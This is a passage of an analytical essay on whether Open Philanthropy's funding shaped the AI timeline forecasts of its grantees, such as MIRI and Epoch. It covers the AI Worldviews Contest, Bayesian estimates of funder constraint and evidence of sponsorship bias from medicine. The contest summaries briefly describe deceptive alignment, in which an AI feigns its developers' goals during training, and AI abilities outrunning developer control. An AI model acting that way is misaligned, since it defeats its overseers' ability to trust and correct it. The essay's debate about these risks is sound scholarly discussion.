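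There is less evidence that the essay influenced what the funder believed. The funder's dates moved toward Yudkowsky's, but apparently not because of his argument. Yudkowsky said that his essay had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy, that he had expected this, and that he therefore made little further effort to persuade an organization he considered beyond repair. Karnofsky had read the essay closely enough to answer with extensive quotations. Cotra shortened her timeline eight months later, but she did so by correcting her own model, not by abandoning it. Davidson already had his spreadsheet by the month the essay appeared.

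One commenter thought even this counted in the funder's favor, since an organization that substantially corrects itself within two years is not hopelessly broken. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who remembered disagreeing with parts of the reports, saw them as honest attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky granted that they were honest, but thought the staff had failed to keep friends and funders from influencing their beliefs because they did not realize how hard that was.

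Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grew from $500,000 to $7.7 million over four years in which MIRI was consistently more pessimistic than its funder, so disagreement about the danger evidently did not rule out support. MIRI's reputation may have limited that support, however. A commenter repeated a rumor that Open Philanthropy did not want to be seen taking MIRI seriously, because academics regarded MIRI as cranks, and claimed that it had kept the first grant small for that reason. The funder's records partly confirm this. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it had limited the grant mainly because of the quality and relevance of MIRI's research, but in 2017 it added that a larger grant might have signaled too strong an endorsement.

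The only sign that MIRI lost money over its views is that it received no grant after 2020, which could have several explanations. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that it would need a stronger case for the research, and it may finally have acted on that warning. Its staff may have rejected MIRI's premises, as Yudkowsky's memory of the conversation suggests. Or MIRI may not have asked, since Yudkowsky had already given up on the funder. He suspected that Open Philanthropy welcomed disagreement only from people who expected later AI or less danger. The grant record partly fits that suspicion, since Epoch and FRI both received larger grants after contradicting the funder and MIRI received none after the 2021 essay. But Epoch's growth rates pointed to earlier AI, and its grants continued. Proving that MIRI lost funding for its dissent would require evidence that it applied again and that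 the funder refused because of its forecasts.

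## How a funder's views reach its grantees, and what open disagreement proves

MIRI received no grant after 2020, and outsiders cannot tell whether its dissent was the reason. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. A grantee that appears to expect transformative AI in the same decade as its funder may have checked the funder's reasoning and found it sound. It may also have trusted the funder's researchers without checking, held the same view before it applied, or kept quiet about a different view for fear of losing the next grant.

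### Four routes to agreement

If Cotra and Davidson had convinced grantees by argument alone, the people who studied their reports most closely would still dispute particular numbers where the reasoning was weak. Some of their corrections would point toward earlier AI and others toward later AI. Researchers without grants would also find the reports convincing about as often as grantees did.

Deference is different because the person who defers has not checked the argument. Someone who deferred to Cotra would have moved their forecast from 2050 to 2040 when she did, perhaps without knowing what had changed. If grantees deferred, dissent would come mainly from organizations with their own data, on questions they had studied. Deference does not require money either, since people can trust a researcher who has nothing to give them.

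Choosing which applicants to fund produces agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 organizations apply for grants and half of them share the funder's forecasts. If the funder supports 30 from that half and 10 from the other, three-quarters of its grantees will agree with it. Most dissent would then come from people who changed their minds after getting the money, as Sevilla did when he grew more skeptical of AI risk while running Epoch. Few grantees would reject the cause, because people who think AI safety is a waste of money rarely apply for AI safety grants.

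When grantees fear losing money, what they publish differs from what they believe. Those who speak up would mostly have other donors or be about to leave, like Erdil, who published his twenty-year timeline after announcing his move to Mechanize. They would correct a growth rate more readily than question the purpose of the grant. The direction of their dissent would depend on what they thought the funder would tolerate.

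| Route | Who dissents | On what | In which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People who know the subject well | Points where the evidence is weak or new | Wherever the evidence leads |
| Deference | People with their own data or models | Questions they have studied themselves | Either |
| Selection | People who changed their minds after getting a grant | Details, rarely the importance of the cause | Either, within the range the funder finds reasonable |
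| Fear | People with other donors or about to leave | Inputs more than the purpose of the grant | Whichever way they think the funder tolerates |

A funder's views can reach its grantees by several routes at once. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky blamed both selection and money but had no estimate of how much each contributed. He put more of the blame on the people who select and pay researchers than on the researchers.

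How much each route contributes matters because each needs a different remedy. A promise of editorial independence reduces fear but does nothing about selection, since a funder can keep that promise and still choose grantees who already share its views.

### What grantees and insiders remember

Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes tried not to influence the people they paid. Shah recalled that when he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he asked someone from the funder what they believed about a particular question. The person declined to answer, so that grantees would not fit their views too closely to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating. He argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to simply adopt the funder's beliefs, but granted that some researchers might have conformed.

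This kind of silence counters deference and fear, because a grantee cannot copy or flatter an opinion it does not know. It doesn't affect selection, because the funder still knows its own opinion when it chooses whom to fund. It also had limited effect at an organization whose staff published forecasts hundreds of pages long.

Yudkowsky remembers staff doing the opposite by telling MIRI which premises to address if it wanted money. Both memories could be accurate. Shah was already working at a funded center, where a hint from the funder might have distorted research in progress, while MIRI wanted to know how to get funding. Employees may also have had different habits.

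Shah accepted that some communities deferred heavily to the funder, but he attributed this more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to their control of money. He pointed out that many people defer to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups of followers underestimate how much they defer. Yudkowsky has no comparable grant budget, so if people adopt his views without being paid to, they might have adopted Cotra's that way too.

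A small survey supports this. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that in October 2022, 91 users of two online forums named the people whose judgment on timelines they relied on most. They named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano and Yudkowsky were among the next most common answers.

A commenter on *Deference on AI timelines* also wrote that Epoch, when it weighed other people's forecasts, gave less weight to Cotra than the respondents did, and more to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters. Epoch depended on the funder's money, yet it deferred less to the funder's researcher than forum users did, many of whom probably had no grant to protect. If fear of losing funding had caused the deference, Epoch would have deferred more. But anyone could take the survey, and people cannot report deference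 they have not noticed. One reader of the results suspected that Cotra's dates of 2040 and 2050 had heavily influenced even the opinions they thought of as their own.

Other testimony describes people withholding their views for a reason other than money. One participant in the 2025 debate recalled a private talk on AI in 2018, hosted by about two people whom the funder worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they worried that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. As a result, anyone who knew only what people around the funder said publicly would have thought they expected AI later than some of them did.

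In another case, two researchers who wrote a paper criticizing the prevailing approach to existential risk reported that colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could cut off funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The researchers did not know whether the fear was justified, and they published anyway. In 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors wrote that he had sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He runs his own fund and was arguing for more large funders, so he had an interest in making this point.

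None of these accounts describes a grantee changing or withholding a forecast to please the funder. They show that some people in the field feared the funder, but they seem to have worried more about personal criticism and strategy than about forecast dates. One critic who had dealt with Open Philanthropy for years made a similar distinction in 2024. He thought the staff were willing to work with people who criticized them, but that an organization could lose a grant for publicly criticizing Good Ventures or its main donor.

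That donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, attributed his apparent power to the lack of other funders and said he did not have structural control over Open Philanthropy. He hoped that other donors would make it more independent of him. But if no other funder can replace the money, a grantee has a reason to be careful even when the donor wants no such influence.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

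In March 2023, Open Philanthropy offered to pay people for essays that changed its views on AI. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays on either the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 1, 2043, or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe by losing control of it. The contest succeeded one that the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started before FTX collapsed.

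A panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged the entries, giving two-thirds of the weight to considerations that changed their beliefs and one-third to clearer concepts. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The organizers kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one person's beliefs, the same worry Shah had encountered. But they told entrants that the funder's published work broadly represented the panel's views.

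The philosopher David Thorstad asked for outside judges for Open Philanthropy's prize. He thought effective altruists had unusual views about AI, and cited social science research suggesting that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their existing beliefs. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put only one or two of its own people on the panel and give entrants at least six months. Open Philanthropy's deadline was less than three months away, although the prize was also open to work published since the previous September.

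Schukraft replied that the organizers had considered outside judges but decided against them because the essays were meant to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. He shared the concern about groupthink, expected most entries to come from people with the funder's basic worldview, and admitted that the judges might miss a good point from someone with a very different one. His answer makes sense for a funder that wants to improve its own decisions. But the results show which essays Open Philanthropy's staff found useful, and those essays weren't necessarily right.

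Schukraft announced six winners from 135 entries in September 2023. The two first prizes were worth $50,000 each, the second prizes $37,500 and the third prizes $25,000.

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for the only winning essay about timelines. They argued from interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make borrowing more expensive, as in a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

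r = ρ + δ + θg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, the level Davidson called explosive, gives 31%. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2%, so investors were not expecting transformative AI within the next few decades.

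The essay implies that the markets are either right or badly wrong. Critics took the second view, replying that few traders had ever thought about AGI, so interest rates were evidence only that the markets had ignored it. One critic added that AI might push rates down by making investment more attractive and so encouraging people to save.

The other five winners argued that AI was less dangerous than many people feared:

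- Quintin Pope won the other first prize for an attack on the "sharp left turn," the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of its developers' control. People who expect this often point to how quickly humans overtook other animals. Pope argued that the human leap depended on peculiarities of evolution, especially that most of what an animal learns dies with it, and that AI training has no such limit waiting to be removed.
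- David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals during training, below 1% by default. In his account, a model would learn what its developers wanted before it could form long-term plans to deceive them.
- Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the danger from how often broadly comparable events had led to catastrophe or takeover.
- Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people would probably not threaten humanity's existence, however capable it became.
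- Alex Bates combined many people's estimates for each step toward disaster and got a risk of about 1.6%.

Bates's result depends on how he averaged the experts' estimates. Suppose two experts put a risk at 20% and 0.2%. The ordinary average is 10.1%. Bates used the geometric average of the odds. For these two experts, that means multiplying their odds, 0.25 and 0.002, and taking the square root, which gives about 0.022, or a risk of 2.2%. Commenters calculated that an ordinary average of his data would have been 9.7%, close to the 10% that Shah attributed to the funder. One of them defended the geometric method because it has done well in forecasting contests, but thought Bates was wrong to treat the steps as independent. Bates had built on Carlsmith's model, so the contest rewarded a more elaborate version of the step-by-step multiplication that Yudkowsky blames for low estimates of AI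 risk.

Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records the $225,000 as spending on AI risk. Open Philanthropy paid $300,000 in total for challenges to its views on AI, including the separate $75,000 for FRI's tournament. All of these challenges suggested that AI would come later or do less harm than the funder thought.

The organizers said it was unsurprising that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than they were, because they had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview. They also said the essays had not changed the judges' views very much. In the announcement, they wrote that judges had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and they asked researchers not to treat the winning topics as a guide to what the funder wanted. At least one reader feared that people would defer to the essays anyway because Open Philanthropy had chosen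 them.

The explanation is incomplete, because an essay arguing for earlier AI or greater danger would have challenged the judges just as much. A judge who put AGI by 2043 at 10% could move down by at most ten percentage points but up by as many as 90. The emphasis on new considerations may account for some of the imbalance. Cotra had constantly been hearing that her timelines were too long, so the staff probably knew the arguments for early AI much better than the arguments against it.

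Yudkowsky, who already considered the funder too relaxed about AI, thought this one-sided result was predictable. He called the winning essays "we need two Stalins" critiques, after a joke about criticism that only asks for more of the same. Such essays let the funder look daring without hearing anything it found threatening.

The participant who had defended the superforecasters answered that the reverse was equally plausible. A dysfunctional funder might want forecasters more alarmed than itself, because they would make its own position look moderate. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's theory, which can fit almost any result if the funder may secretly want disagreement. The same participant believed that Open Philanthropy's staff were not excited by the entries and had run the contest only because the Future Fund collapsed.

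Yudkowsky is right about who won, but judging whether the panel was biased requires knowing who entered, and Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown of the entries. If skeptics had written half of the good entries and the judges had ignored which side each entry argued, the chance that all six winners would be skeptics would have been 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. With skeptics writing 90% of the good entries, it would have been 53%. At least one losing entry, by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, argued that corrections to the biological anchors report should shorten timelines, so the judges had some opportunity to reward the other side.

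### How much one dissenter proves

Open disagreement by a grantee counts against the theory that a funder controls what its grantees publish, but how much it counts depends on the alternative. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of seeing dissent if constraint is weak ÷ probability of seeing it if constraint is stronger)

Suppose the probability that at least one grantee openly dissents is 0.9 if the funder constrains its grantees weakly and 0.6 if it constrains them moderately. Someone who considers the two equally likely and then sees a dissenting report should multiply even odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability of weak constraint from 50% to 60%.

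Near-total censorship is much easier to refute. If the probability of dissent under it is only 0.05, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and weak constraint goes from even odds to about 95% likely. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the probabilities become 58% for weak constraint, 39% for moderate constraint and 3% for near-total censorship. These inputs are invented, but with any plausible ones, a single dissenting report would be strong evidence against near-total censorship and only weak evidence against moderate constraint, where grantees are cautious.

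Near-total censorship is also a more extreme theory than it may sound. If a funder has 30 grantees and each has only a 5% chance of dissenting openly, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. For that probability to fall to 5%, each grantee's chance would have to be below 0.2%. Anyone who looks for dissent among many grantees is therefore likely to find some, even if most of them are afraid to dissent.

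Counting more dissenters adds less evidence than it seems to, because the known cases are not independent. Six independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and make weak constraint 92% likely. But Epoch's staff wrote several of the publications, under one director and with money from one funder, so Epoch's unusual candor could explain all of those.

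The kind of dissent matters more. A grantee would probably correct a growth rate under either weak or moderate constraint, so the ratio for that is close to 1. Suppose instead that a grantee's director publicly doubts the danger the grant is meant to reduce. If the probability of this were 0.3 under weak constraint and 0.05 under moderate constraint, the ratio would be 6, and starting from even odds, a single case would make weak constraint 86% likely. Sevilla expressed this kind of dissent after Mechanize was founded, but he spoke in a personal capacity, which lowers the ratio.

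### Sponsorship in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how money influences conclusions. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

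If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 studies funded by its manufacturer would do so. The other 36 would disappoint the manufacturer. Ten manufacturer-funded studies would have about a 99% chance of including at least one disappointing result, compared with 99.9% for ten independent studies. A critic would be wrong to cite that one result as proof of independence, because the bias affects the proportion of studies that favor the product.

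The usual quality checks did not explain the difference, since manufacturers' studies generally did no worse on them and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment. A company can get a favorable answer from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a low dose of a competitor's, or by choosing an outcome on which the drug does well. Forecasters make similar choices when they pick a milestone or decide which past events to compare with AI.

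A funder's influence can be much larger where authors rely on judgment. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. This comparison cannot separate selection from fear, since the industry may have hired scientists who already doubted the harm.

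Neither figure applies to AI forecasting. A drug company profits from one particular answer, while Open Philanthropy gives money away and would waste it if its forecasts were wrong. Drug companies also often design the trial and control the data, whereas Epoch asks for full editorial independence. Finally, it is clear which result a drug company wants, but Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether Open Philanthropy preferred forecasts of early or late AI.

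Other differences make forecasting more vulnerable than drug research to a funder's influence. A drug trial has a written plan and measures something that other researchers can measure again. A forecast of AI in 2045 rests on dozens of judgment calls, and nobody can check the answer for years. Many drug studies can also be compared with independent ones, while a large share of the people who study AI timelines have worked for the funder or received its grants, or have hoped to.

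### Evidence missing from the public record

Medicine also has a way of finding unpublished studies. American regulators require companies to submit their trials when they seek approval for a drug, whether or not a journal publishes the results. Turner and colleagues used these records to study 74 antidepressant trials in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). The regulators considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were presented accurately. Doctors who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the regulators' figure was 51%.

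Nobody keeps such a register for AI forecasts. Unpublished drafts would be the nearest equivalent, and would help most in detecting fear of contradicting the funder. Suppose six grantees have openly contradicted their funder. There are seven or eight dissenters if 80% of those who disagree say so, but 15 if only 40% do, nine of them silent. The public record is the same in both cases. Drafts would also show whether authors softened their conclusions before publication, although they sometimes do so for good reasons, such as a reviewer finding a mistake.

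One participant in the 2025 debate suggested publishing hashes of beliefs as a partial remedy for secrecy. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Someone could post the hash of a forecast today and reveal the forecast years later, and anyone could then confirm that it had not changed. The advisers who demanded confidentiality in 2018 could have used this method to prove how early they expected AI. It works only if people choose to reveal the text, so it would not expose the views of anyone who remained afraid.

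Rejected applications would help to measure how much Open Philanthropy selects for agreement. If it turned down organizations with unwelcome forecasts more often than others with equally good proposals, its grantees would agree with it even if they were free to speak. The comparison would have to account for quality, since an applicant with an unusual forecast may also have a weak plan. The 2016 review of MIRI is a rare published example of Open Philanthropy's reasoning about an applicant it doubted, and in that case it still made a grant, though a smaller one.

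A funder could learn more by asking applicants for their forecasts when they apply and again two years later. Differences between the initial forecasts of successful and rejected applicants would point to selection. If grantees then moved toward the funder's view and rejected applicants did not, that would suggest one of the other routes. Differences between grantees' anonymous and public answers would indicate fear. Grantees who could explain and defend the funder's reasoning would be more likely to have been persuaded than to have deferred.

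Critics who never wanted the funder's money show what people believe without it, but they differ from grantees in other ways. The economists who doubt explosive growth, for instance, were trained differently from most AI safety researchers, which alone could explain their skepticism. Former grantees make a better comparison because the same person has made forecasts with and without a grant at stake. If fear of losing funding had restrained them, their forecasts should move away from the funder's once they no longer need its support. Erdil's forecast instead moved toward the funder's after he announced that he was leaving Epoch. The timeline he then published was about ten years shorter than his previous one and closer to the dates that Cotra and Davidson had published.
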